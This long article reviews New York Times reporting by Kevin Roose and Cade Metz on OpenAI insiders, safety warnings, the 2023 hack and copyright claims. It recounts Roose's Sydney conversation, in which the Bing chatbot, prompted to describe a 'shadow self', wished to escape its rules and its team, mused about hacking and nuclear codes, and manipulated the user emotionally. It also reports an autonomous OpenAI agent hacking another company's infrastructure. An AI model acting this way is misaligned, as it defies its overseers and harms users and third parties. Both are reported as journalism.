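# Kevin Roose and Cade Metz: New York Times reporting on OpenAI insiders and AI safety

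## The reporters, their podcast and OpenAI before June 2024

In 2024 The New York Times published three stories that drew on people inside OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. Kevin Roose, then a technology columnist at the paper, wrote the June story, about current and former employees who accused OpenAI of racing recklessly towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do anything the human brain can do. Cade Metz, a reporter who covers AI, wrote the July story, about a 2023 hack that OpenAI had kept from the public, and the October story, about a former researcher who said the company had broken copyright law.

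### A columnist and a reporter

Roose joined the Times in 2011 to write about Wall Street banks. He left for New York magazine and a television series about technology, then returned in 2017 as a columnist, according to Roush (2026), in *Tech columnist Roose departing NY Times*. Metz, who had been a senior writer at Wired, joined the paper the same year. He had studied English at Duke University and spent his summers as a programming intern at IBM, according to GrepBeat's *Raleigh Native/Duke Alum’s “Genius Makers” Profiles AI Pioneers* (2021).

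In March 2021 Metz published *Genius Makers*, a history of the neural network, software that learns from examples and underlies today's chatbots. The book follows the lives of about a dozen researchers, according to Kirkus Reviews. One is Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, whose quarrel with its chief executive is described below. Metz had therefore been talking to the people who build these systems for years before ChatGPT drew wide attention to their work.

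Roose is a columnist, so he can argue, write in the first person and tell readers what he fears, as long as his facts hold up. Metz is a news reporter, so he is supposed to keep his opinions out and attribute each contested claim to a named or anonymous source. Roose's *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023) was about his own alarm at a Microsoft chatbot. When Metz, Mickle and Isaac wrote about OpenAI's boardroom in November 2023, they based the sensitive parts on an email they had seen and on unnamed people "familiar with the board’s deliberations". A worry expressed in a Roose column may therefore be his own, while one in a Metz story should come from a source, though Metz still chooses whom to quote.

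### Hard Fork

Roose also had a podcast, a weekly chat show. He had wanted to make something looser after hosting *Rabbit Hole*, a 2020 Times audio series on internet radicalisation. In *Leaving The Times*, his farewell essay of June 2026, he wrote that the best chat shows had several hosts with real chemistry. His co-host was Casey Newton, a friend who had never worked at the Times but had reported for the technology site The Verge before starting his own newsletter, Platformer. Roose chose him for his reporting, his background in improv comedy and "just enough disagreements between us" to keep the talk interesting.

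The Times turned down Roose and Newton's first pitch, a three-host show about crypto and the metaverse. Then the technology journalist Kara Swisher gave up her Times podcast, and they took over its feed. Hard Fork began on 7 October 2022 and ran until August 2026. Weekly episodes had three segments, which combined the hosts' discussion of the news with interviews and listeners' voices. Roose valued the format partly because it let him be unsure. "We can change our minds," he told Longform, whereas print pieces "feel so permanent". OpenAI released ChatGPT within two months of the launch, and the hosts soon devoted the show almost entirely to AI.

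That made their conflicts of interest matter more. The Times has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft since December 2023 over the use of its articles to train AI models. When Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, joined the hosts on stage for a live episode in 2025, he brought up the suit almost at once, The American Bazaar reported.

Newton has a personal conflict of interest, which he discloses in Platformer's *Ethics policy*. His boyfriend became a software engineer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, in January 2025, and the two got engaged in February 2026. Newton says his partner does not act as a source or pass him confidential information. He also told Hard Fork's listeners about the engagement and his fiancé's employer in February 2026, according to the *Casey Newton* page on Kris Yotam's wiki. He puts a disclosure above his newsletter columns on AI, such as "My boyfriend works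 at Anthropic" in Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*. Newton did not write the three 2024 stories, and they appeared before his partner took the job, so this conflict does not affect them. The lawsuit is relevant to those stories because Roose and Metz both worked for a company that was in court against OpenAI.

### Sydney

Roose's best-known piece on AI before 2024 came from a two-hour conversation with the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine, Bing, on the night of Valentine's Day 2023. Microsoft was trying to revive Bing with OpenAI's technology, and had given a group of journalists and other testers early access that February. Roose initially liked the new Bing so much that he wrote that it had replaced Google as his favourite search engine.

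Roose began by asking the chatbot about its name and rules. He then brought up Carl Jung's idea of a "shadow self", the part of a person that holds repressed desires, and asked the chatbot to describe its own and to be "as unfiltered as possible". It replied that it wanted to be free of its rules and of the Bing team, to be powerful, and to be alive. In answer to further questions, it wrote about hacking and propaganda, and then about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, at which point a safety filter appeared to delete the message. About an hour in, the chatbot said that it was really Sydney, Microsoft's code name for it, and that it was in love with him. The name had already leaked, and Roose had used it in one of his first questions. The chatbot insisted that he did not love his wife. When Roose asked for help buying a garden rake, it helped him and then went back to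 declaring its love.

Roose conceded in the column that he had pushed the system out of its comfort zone, and the transcript supports this. The chatbot prefaced its dark wishes by saying that this was "just an experiment". McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, read the exchange as a kind of improvised scene, which fits how such models work, since they continue whatever text they have in front of them. This reading explains the shadow-self passages better than the talk of love, which Roose had not asked for and spent much of the second hour trying to escape.

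Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that the chat was "part of the learning process" and that nobody could have discovered such things in the lab. Scott did not know why the chatbot had professed love, but thought the length of the session might have contributed. Microsoft then limited the length of sessions. Roose told The Ringer in 2023 that the company first set the limit at about 11 responses, lowered it to five and then began to relax it. The chatbot also stopped answering questions about its feelings.

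Scott's remark about the lab looks weaker in light of a report published a week later. In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) reported that a user in India had complained on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 about abusive replies from a chatbot named Sydney. Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had been testing earlier models under that name in India since late 2020. If the complaint was genuine, Microsoft had received a warning nearly three months before Roose chatted with Sydney.

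Roose wrote that the chatbot, Sydney, was not sentient, that it could talk about destructive acts but not carry them out, and that its makers might never know exactly why it had answered as it did. He had thought the main problem with chatbots was factual error, but now he worried that they would learn to influence people, "sometimes persuading them to act in destructive and harmful ways", and perhaps one day carry out dangerous acts themselves. This was a columnist's judgement from one long conversation, but it shows he was already open to warnings about AI more than a year before OpenAI's employees came forward with theirs.

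### From nonprofit laboratory to ChatGPT

Altman, Elon Musk, Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Newton explained in Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* that the founders had also considered a government project, which they thought infeasible, and an ordinary start-up, which they rejected because they did not want a single for-profit company to control a superintelligence. They set out to raise $1 billion in donations, then found that training large models would cost far more.

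In 2019 they therefore put a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit. The subsidiary could take investors' money, including $1 billion from Microsoft, but the nonprofit's small board stayed in charge and could, on paper, halt the work of a business worth billions. Each director owed a duty to "humanity, not OpenAI investors", according to the company's website.

ChatGPT made OpenAI's business side much harder to halt. Released in November 2022, it had a million users within five days and 100 million monthly users within two months, according to *The Year A.I. Ate the Internet* (Halpern, 2023). The board had no advance notice. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," former director Helen Toner said in an interview covered by Fortune (2024). Newton, citing The Atlantic, wrote that OpenAI had rushed the chatbot out partly because it feared that Anthropic, which former OpenAI researchers had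 founded in 2021, was about to launch its own. By that account, the race that employees complained about in 2024 was under way before ChatGPT's release.

In July 2023 Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and his colleague Jan Leike formed the superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems far more capable than people. By October the company had reduced Sutskever's responsibilities, and he was at odds with Altman, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s Altman ouster was result of drawn-out tensions* (2023).

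### The firing and return of Sam Altman

The board had six members that autumn. Altman, Sutskever and the company's president, Greg Brockman, worked at OpenAI. The other three were outsiders: Toner, who directed strategy at a Georgetown University research centre; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders fired Altman. In the announcement OpenAI posted that day, the board wrote that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no example (OpenAI, 2023).

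The hosts of Hard Fork happened to interview Altman on the Wednesday, two days before the board fired him. He had run into Newton earlier that month and suggested a conversation about AI's long-term future. They asked him about copyright, open-source models and how to avoid the worst outcomes. He told them that "the future is gonna be great", a line the show later quoted in its Online News Association awards entry, *Mayhem at OpenAI*. Roose and Newton released the interview on the Monday in an emergency episode, one of three they made in five days. Altman seems to have had no idea during the interview that he was about to be fired, and the recording gives no reason for the board's decision.

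People at OpenAI gave inconsistent explanations for Altman's firing. Sutskever told staff that it would help make sure AGI benefited all of humanity. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the cause was a breakdown in communication, not malfeasance or safety. Emmett Shear, whom the board brought in as interim chief executive, also denied that the board had fired Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. By Monday, Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman their own laboratory, and more than 95 percent of OpenAI's employees had signed a letter threatening to quit. Sutskever signed it too. Altman got his job back late on Tuesday. Of the directors who had fired him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

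Metz and colleagues reported much of the missing background that week. They had seen an email in which Altman told colleagues that he had reprimanded Toner over a research paper, which he thought criticised OpenAI's safety efforts while praising Anthropic's. They reported that the directors had deadlocked for months over whom to appoint to empty seats. Three unnamed people also told them that the researchers who left to found Anthropic had first tried to get the board to push Altman out, which Anthropic denied. Newton thought that the board had "overplayed its hand" and failed OpenAI as an institution, but that it was right to worry about the terms on which companies build this technology.

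Sworn testimony later backed up parts of the Times account. Sutskever testified in October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he agrees that he at one point supported removing Toner. He also recalls her telling executives that OpenAI's destruction would be consistent with its mission, a remark close to one that Metz and colleagues had reported. He describes a 52-page memo that they had not reported, which he wrote at the outside directors' request and sent to them by disappearing email. In it he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", and he thought Altman should be dismissed.

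The memo was weaker than its length suggests. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked several of her accounts with the people they concerned. One charge involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI body responsible for reviewing new models for major risks before release. When asked whether Altman had wanted a new model to go through that review, Sutskever admitted that he had only thought he knew. He called the board's process "rushed".

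However, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of The Wall Street Journal, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that the joint safety body had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved one. This may reconcile the rival explanations for his firing. The directors probably fired Altman because they no longer believed what he told them, and some of what he had told them concerned safety approvals. It is hard to be surer because the law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI's new board, gave its findings only in oral briefings, as the journalist Ronan Farrow explains in *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, and the public got only a press release of about 800 words.

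### May 2024

Sutskever never really resumed his old role, and he and Leike both left OpenAI in mid-May 2024. Sutskever left politely, but Leike wrote on X that the company had put product launches ahead of safety and that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. OpenAI disbanded the superalignment team and moved its remaining members into other groups.

On 28 May Toner shared the interview in which she said she had learned about ChatGPT from Twitter. She had recorded it a few weeks earlier and called it her first long interview since the investigation of Altman's firing closed. In it she said the board had taken so long to act because Altman always had an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for whatever was troubling the board. Roose's story about the employees appeared a week later.

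## June 2024: Roose on Daniel Kokotajlo and the employees' warning

Roose's story, *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance*, ran on 4 June 2024 and also appeared in the NZ Herald. He reported that nine current and former OpenAI employees had come together because they feared the company was putting profit and growth ahead of safety as it pursued AGI. They also accused it of using harsh exit contracts to keep people quiet. Their main spokesman, 31-year-old Daniel Kokotajlo, had recently left OpenAI's governance division. He said the company was "recklessly racing" to build AGI first. The same day, the group published an open letter, known as the Right to Warn letter, asking AI companies to let staff raise safety concerns without fear of punishment.

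Kokotajlo had witnessed some of what he described and had heard other parts from colleagues. His statements about AGI and catastrophe were forecasts. Roose mostly made these differences clear, but a reader can easily lose track of them in a story with one main character.

### What Kokotajlo saw and what he expected

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to forecast AI progress. He said that in 2023 he told Altman the company should "pivot to safety" by spending more time and money on guarding against AI's risks and less on improving its models. By his account, Altman claimed to agree, but little changed afterward. Roose did not report Altman's version of the conversation. Sutskever and Toner have made similar complaints about Altman, but theirs concern other conversations and cannot confirm this one.

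Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024. He told his team by email that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence. In a statement on X on the day of Roose's story, he said that he had joined in the hope that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its models improved. The newsletter writer thezvi reproduced the statement in *OpenAI #8*.

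When Kokotajlo left OpenAI, he refused to sign a nondisparagement agreement, which would have barred him from criticising the company. Refusing put his vested equity at risk. He valued these share-like units, which he had already earned, at about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. He said on X that the paperwork and his messages with OpenAI made it clear he would lose the equity within 60 days if he did not sign. This part of his story is the best documented, because Vox had published some of the documents in May and OpenAI had already admitted that its standard paperwork contained such clauses.

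Kokotajlo's broadest charge was that OpenAI's safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. This was his impression as an insider, and the only example Roose gave was a disputed test of Bing in India. Another former employee, the research engineer William Saunders, complained of an attitude of releasing things first and fixing them afterwards, but Roose quoted no specific incident from him.

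In an earlier job at an AI safety organisation, Kokotajlo had thought AGI might arrive in 2050. By June 2024 he gave it a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2027. He put his p(doom), the probability that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, at 70 percent. Roose explained the change in timeline only by saying that Kokotajlo had seen how quickly AI was improving, and gave no reasoning for the 70 percent. He also reported that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios.

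The 70 percent p(doom) was Kokotajlo's own estimate. The letter contains no probabilities, and its signatories listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to a loss of control over AI that could end in human extinction. A reader could reject his estimate and still agree with the letter.

### Thirteen signatures and four demands

The published letter had 13 signatories. Five former OpenAI employees signed by name: Kokotajlo, Saunders, Jacob Hilton, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler. Four current and two former OpenAI employees signed anonymously. The other two were Neel Nanda, who worked at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, and Ramana Kumar, who had previously worked there. The prominent computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

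This makes 11 people from OpenAI and two from DeepMind, the count Newton gave in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). Roose's figure of nine matches the five named people plus the four anonymous current employees. He may have left out the two anonymous former employees, or they may have signed after he finished reporting. He mentioned the DeepMind signatories separately.

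In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems and have only weak obligations to tell governments, and none to tell the public. Employees could fill the gap, but confidentiality agreements stopped them from speaking to anyone except the companies themselves. They asked companies to commit to four principles:

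1. Companies will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk-related concerns, or punish such criticism by withholding vested benefits.
2. They will give current and former employees a verifiably anonymous way to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise.
3. They will support a culture of open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well as with those bodies, provided that staff protect trade secrets.
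4. They will not retaliate against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar who represented the group without charge, told Roose that existing whistleblower protections were not enough because they usually cover reports of illegal activity. Much of what worried the signatories was legal because nobody had regulated it yet. An employee who thought a company was about to release a dangerous model might have no crime to report. Lessig had previously advised Frances Haugen, who accused Facebook of putting profits ahead of safety.

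The fourth principle drew the most serious objection. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, thought some whistleblower protection was necessary but said the letter would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose secrets on their own judgement. He pointed out that laboratory staff had long been free to discuss p(doom) publicly if they kept confidential information to themselves. He argued that if they broke that trust, product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had brought her into launch discussions knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable.

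Achiam overstated what the signatories had asked for. They accepted that staff should avoid revealing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous process existed, should use it first. But they wanted people to remain free to go public until then, and the principle doesn't specify who decides whether a process is adequate. Thezvi, who is otherwise very critical of OpenAI, supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. That seems about right to me as a reading of the text, though Hilton gave a reasonable argument for a fallback. He said that if OpenAI gave a team too little time to carry out the company's published safety framework, the team could tell only OpenAI.

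OpenAI spokeswoman Lindsey Held told Roose that the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial" and would keep engaging with governments and civil society. She added that employees already had ways to raise concerns, including an anonymous integrity hotline. OpenAI did not address the principles one by one. A company hotline does not meet the second principle, which would also let staff take concerns to regulators and an independent body.

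### The test in India

Kokotajlo's example of a failed safety procedure involved the Deployment Safety Board, a joint Microsoft and OpenAI review body. In 2022, he said, Microsoft quietly began testing a new version of Bing in India, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4. Colleagues told him that Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. He also said the board learned of the tests from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

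Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, denied this to Roose, saying the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft had first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it.

Some of Microsoft's earlier statements were compatible with Shaw's denial. Fortune (2023) reported that the company confirmed in March 2023 that the new Bing had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks, which dates its use to the February preview. Microsoft had also said, in a statement also reported by Semafor, that the Indian tests began with "earlier models". But those tests could have switched to a newer model by 2022.

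Shaw's mention of a predecessor is odder, because Microsoft (2023) wrote in a document for the UK's AI Safety Summit that it and OpenAI had established the joint board's processes in 2021 and had used them to review GPT-4. Perhaps the processes existed before the board had its final form. Even so, approval of the 2023 release would not show that anybody had approved a test in 2022.

Later reporting supported Kokotajlo. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Hagey reported that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the joint committee's approval and that Altman had not told OpenAI's directors. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in The New Yorker that an employee had taken Tasha McCauley aside as she left an OpenAI board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had briefed the directors for many hours without mentioning it, according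 to the article, which thezvi quoted in *OpenAI #16*. Hilton, who worked at OpenAI at the time and later signed the letter, told the magazine that the episode "was kind of completely ignored".

In that passage Farrow and Marantz called the product an early version of ChatGPT, so it is better evidence of the missing review than of which model Microsoft used. The Indian outlet Madhyamam reported in *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026) that Microsoft reversed its position after the New Yorker article and confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India. Madhyamam did not quote or date Microsoft's statement, so the timing is uncertain, especially as Hagey had already reported the use of GPT-4 as fact. It is also unclear whether Microsoft admitted that it had lacked approval or only that it had used the model.

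Kokotajlo was probably right about both the model and the missing approval, and Shaw's denial about the model was probably wrong. Madhyamam wrote that OpenAI had advised against the test and that Microsoft went ahead anyway. If so, Microsoft committed the original breach, and the case against OpenAI depends on what it did afterwards. There is better evidence that Altman said nothing to his directors than there is for Kokotajlo's claim that the safety board did not try to stop the wider release. Hilton's remark is the closest thing to corroboration of that claim.

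### Newton's criticism

Newton wrote about the letter in Platformer the day it came out, and he was not especially impressed by his co-host's scoop. He said readers hoping for "jaw-dropping allegations" would be disappointed. He described the India test as Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft denied it. He also thought that people who signed such letters failed to connect their fears to the products and policies of the companies they worked for.

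He also suggested that the charges felt "so thin" because the signatories' contracts forbade them to say more. He had some sympathy for them, since journalists also warn about problems that have not happened yet. He concluded that AI workers should be able to discuss what they were seeing.

"Thin" was a fair description of the published evidence. Roose had one example of a safety failure, partly second-hand, and the company involved flatly denied it. But Newton undercounted the specific complaints. The exit paperwork was another, and OpenAI had already conceded it.

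The outcome in India suggests that an accusation can look poorly supported because the people who could support it are not talking. Hilton, for example, knew about the test and signed the letter, but his comment on India appeared in The New Yorker almost two years later. This fits Newton's explanation but does not prove it, since Hilton may have had other reasons for waiting. Confidentiality agreements evidently did not stop Kokotajlo from telling Roose about India.

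More of the detail that Newton wanted emerged later. In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Fortune that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who had worked on long-term risks had left, a claim that Fortune (2025) repeated the following January. Farrow and Marantz looked into OpenAI's public promise to give the superalignment team 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured. Four people who had worked on or closely with the team put the real share at between 1 and 2 percent. This charge is much more concrete than anything in the letter.

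Roose and Newton interviewed Kokotajlo on 7 June in the Hard Fork episode *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024). The producers described it as one of his first public interviews, in which he discussed why he had risked almost $2 million in equity to speak out. They recommended Roose's story and Newton's sceptical column as further reading.

### What happened to the exit agreements

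OpenAI began changing its exit agreements after Vox's reports in May, before Roose's story appeared. The company said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. It promised to remove the nondisparagement clauses from its standard paperwork and to release former employees from theirs. Altman said he was "genuinely embarrassed" not to have known about the agreements. In his statement on 4 June, Kokotajlo welcomed the changes but found it worrying that leaders who had signed off on the policies claimed not to have known about them.

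The releases took different forms, as thezvi documented. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email that released him outright. Saunders described emails with a weaker assurance, in which OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement. Schlatter noticed that he was still obliged not to reveal that the agreement had existed, so he had to ask permission to say he was free of it.

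Kelsey Piper, who had broken the story at Vox, was nevertheless confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the contracts. About half a dozen former employees she had spoken to earlier told her that the company had released them from theirs. She knew of exceptions where the promise not to disparage was mutual, as in Sutskever's case.

Money remained a source of pressure. OpenAI is private, so its staff mostly sell their equity in tender offers, which the company arranges. CNBC found that in at least two of these, former employees could sell no more than $2 million worth, compared with $10 million for current employees. OpenAI then said it would not use equity to make people sign restrictive agreements, and that it did not expect to change its policy of offering everyone the same terms.

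Beth Barnes, another former employee, doubted that the nondisparagement clause had been the main obstacle to criticism. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to discourage it, as did the informal ways a laboratory can make life harder for critics and their colleagues. If she is right, OpenAI's reforms dealt with the most embarrassing restriction but left the more effective ones in place.

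OpenAI restored Kokotajlo's $1.7 million in equity, according to thezvi's summary of an essay Lessig wrote for CNN. Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose the money, but later descriptions of him as someone who walked away from $2 million leave out that he kept his equity.

### Whistleblower law

A company's promise would not close the legal gap Lessig had described, and Kokotajlo went on to argue for public rules. He discussed them with the policy writer Dean Ball in *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. Ball was an unlikely ally, since the podcast's listeners knew him best as a critic of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that included whistleblower protections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

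A year later Newsom signed a narrower law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. It protects employees who work on safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or within the company, and it requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. This covers part of the letter's second principle, but the law does not include the fourth principle's protection for staff who take confidential information to the public.

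### Kokotajlo's forecasts after 2024

Kokotajlo founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, and in April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research, speed it up and reach superintelligence within a few years. Roose covered it in the Times that month. In May, the paper's opinion columnist Ross Douthat interviewed Kokotajlo about it at length in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat, 2025).

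Kokotajlo still put his p(doom) at 70 percent in July 2026, according to The Diary Of CEO's *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026). The podcast's producers described this as the chance of human extinction, a narrower definition than Roose's, so the two figures may not measure quite the same thing. By then Kokotajlo had also written a sequel, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about how to avoid the worst outcomes. In it, he told Lawfare, the United States and China agree to make their AI research highly transparent so that neither feels forced to race. In 2024 he had made a similar point to Roose about companies, which he said were racing each other and "keeping it all secret".

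In June 2024 he told Roose there was a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027. In September 2025 he argued that AGI could arrive by 2029, and in July 2026 he told The Diary Of A CEO that superintelligence could arrive before the end of the decade. These later dates are harder to compare with the first because he described them as possible without giving a probability.

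## July and October 2024: Metz on the OpenAI hack and on Suchir Balaji

On 4 July 2024, a month after Roose's story and the Right to Warn letter, Metz reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems early in 2023 and taken details about the design of its technology. OpenAI had kept the incident from the public for more than a year. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reprinted the story as *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too*.

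### The 2023 breach

Metz relied on two people familiar with the incident, who spoke anonymously because the information was sensitive. They told him that the hacker took the details from an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest work, but never reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. By their account, the hacker could read what staff had written but did not get a model to run. Metz did not describe the posts, so it is unclear how valuable they were.

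Executives told staff about the breach at an all-hands meeting in San Francisco in April 2023 and also told the board. According to the two sources, they kept it from the public because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They also thought national security was not at stake, since in their view the hacker was acting alone and, as far as they knew, had no links to any foreign state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or other law enforcement.

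The first reason explains why customers heard nothing, but it has no bearing on the value of the stolen designs. The second holds only if the executives were right about who the hacker was. Metz did not report how they reached that view, and the FBI, which might have checked it, had no opportunity to do so. OpenAI did not dispute that the breach happened. Its spokeswoman, Liz Bourgeois, called it an incident "which we addressed and shared with our board", so the central fact no longer depends on anonymous sources.

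OpenAI was more open about a later attack, though a failed attack is easier to announce than a successful one. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI announced in October 2024 that a suspected China-based group called SweetSpecter had posed as a ChatGPT user and emailed malware to the company's staff. Security controls had stopped the emails from reaching employees' corporate accounts.

### Aschenbrenner's memo

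Metz named only one critic from inside OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager who had worked on keeping future AI systems from causing serious harm. After the breach, Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He had alluded to the breach on a podcast shortly before Metz's story, without giving the details.

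OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in the spring of 2024. He said the company had dismissed him for leaking other information, and he argued that the decision was politically motivated. Bourgeois said that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised and that they "did not lead to his separation". She also rejected his description of the company's security. Morris (2024), in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*, cited an earlier report in The Information that OpenAI had fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists. Everyone therefore agrees that leaking was the stated reason, but the motive is disputed, and Metz cited no document that would settle it.

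Bourgeois added that OpenAI had dealt with the breach and told its board before Aschenbrenner joined. If so, he did not witness the incident, and the directors did not learn of it from his memo. A slightly shorter version of the story in The Star omits this part of her statement and the line about executives informing the board. Someone who read only that version could easily conclude that Aschenbrenner had exposed a hack the executives were hiding from the board.

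### How Metz weighed the danger

Metz had no evidence that China was involved in this breach, though the reprint's headline mentions China. He called fears of Chinese involvement "not unreasonable", noting that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had testified in June that Chinese hackers used his company's systems to attack federal government networks. Metz also reported problems with tighter security. OpenAI could not legally refuse to employ people because of their nationality, and policy researchers thought that shutting out foreign talent would slow American AI.

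Metz then wrote that there was "not much evidence" that the AI of the day was a significant national security risk. Studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others over the previous year had shown that it was not significantly more dangerous than a search engine. OpenAI and Anthropic both had an obvious interest in that result. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, told the Times that the company's latest technology would probably not do great harm if someone else had it, and that any help it might later give a bad actor was "really speculative". Susan Rice, a former national security adviser, argued that even unlikely scenarios should be taken seriously if their consequences were bad enough. Metz wrote that experts thought the dangers were still years or even decades away.

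Metz's remark about the evidence concerned the models of mid-2024, and later events do not refute it, but "decades" now looks too long. One of the future dangers he listed was AI that could help break into government computers. MLex's *OpenAI security incident should be probed by US Congress, coalition says* (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 50 organisations, researchers and experts asked Congress to investigate an autonomous OpenAI agent's hack of another AI company's infrastructure. The other company was Hugging Face, whose chief executive Metz had quoted in 2024 on China's progress in AI. The signatories called the incident "a historic inflection point" in their letter, which Public Citizen published. They were campaigning for regulation, so this was not an official assessment, but the break-in came only two years after Metz's story.

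### Suchir Balaji's change of mind

Metz's other story, *Former OpenAI Researcher Says the Company Broke Copyright Law*, appeared on 23 October 2024. Suchir Balaji, who was 25, had spent nearly four years at OpenAI. Metz wrote that most insiders who had criticised AI companies were worried about future risks such as new bioweapons, but Balaji thought the damage had already begun. According to extracts in eDiscovery Today (2024), he said chatbots were destroying the commercial viability of the people and businesses whose work had trained them.

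Balaji had worked on WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and then helped gather and organise the internet data used to train GPT-4. At the time he assumed OpenAI was free to use anything online, copyrighted or not. "With a research project, you can, generally speaking, train on any data," he told Metz, as quoted by PetaPixel (2024). He thought harder about it after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and concluded that the company was breaking the law. He left in August 2024 because he no longer wanted to help build technologies he expected to do more harm than good.

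Balaji had other reasons too. He told the Associated Press, in an interview carried by the Inquirer (2024), that he had grown more disillusioned after the board fired and rehired Altman. The departure of Sutskever, one of his mentors, was another reason. Balaji was also worried about chatbots' false statements, but he picked copyright from his "bag of issues" because it was "actually possible to do something about". John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who had recruited him, recalled that Balaji did not share the company's belief that AGI was close.

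Balaji's friends told Fortune that he used to complain about OpenAI's focus on selling software and joked that AGI stood for "adjusted gross income" (Garfinkle and Schwartz, 2025). They did not remember him raising copyright. He may well have kept those thoughts to himself, since even his parents did not know he planned to go public, but copyright was probably not his only reason for leaving.

Garfinkle and Schwartz also pointed out that Balaji disclosed no new inside information, which led some people to question whether he was a whistleblower. OpenAI was already widely known to train its models on text from the internet. Balaji added an engineer's argument that this was illegal and put a full version on his own website.

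### Balaji's case against fair use

Fair use is the US legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it was used, and the effect on its market. *When does generative AI qualify for fair use?* (Balaji, 2024) begins by conceding that a model's outputs are rarely very similar to any text it learned from. But training involves copying those texts, and doing so without permission may be infringement unless fair use covers it. Of the four factors, the paper first considers market effect and purpose, which usually matter most.

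On the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market, Balaji cited a study that found traffic to Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer one another's questions, fell by about 12 percent after ChatGPT's release. The study found no similar decline at Reddit. He also pointed to the homework site Chegg, whose shares fell 40 percent after it reported that ChatGPT was hurting its growth. He said he was not claiming that OpenAI had trained on either Stack Overflow or Chegg. Balaji also argued that because OpenAI was already paying publishers such as News Corp for data, any owner whose work it used for nothing had lost a possible fee.

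The first factor concerns the purpose of the use. Balaji thought ChatGPT replaced its sources, whereas a review that quotes a book may hurt the book's sales but does not replace it. A programmer who wants to know why a computer adds 0.1 and 0.2 and gets 0.30000000000000004 can ask ChatGPT instead of visiting Stack Overflow, and the answer will serve the same purpose in different words. Balaji drew on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision on Andy Warhol's art, which held that a commercial use with much the same purpose as the original is likely to count against the copier.

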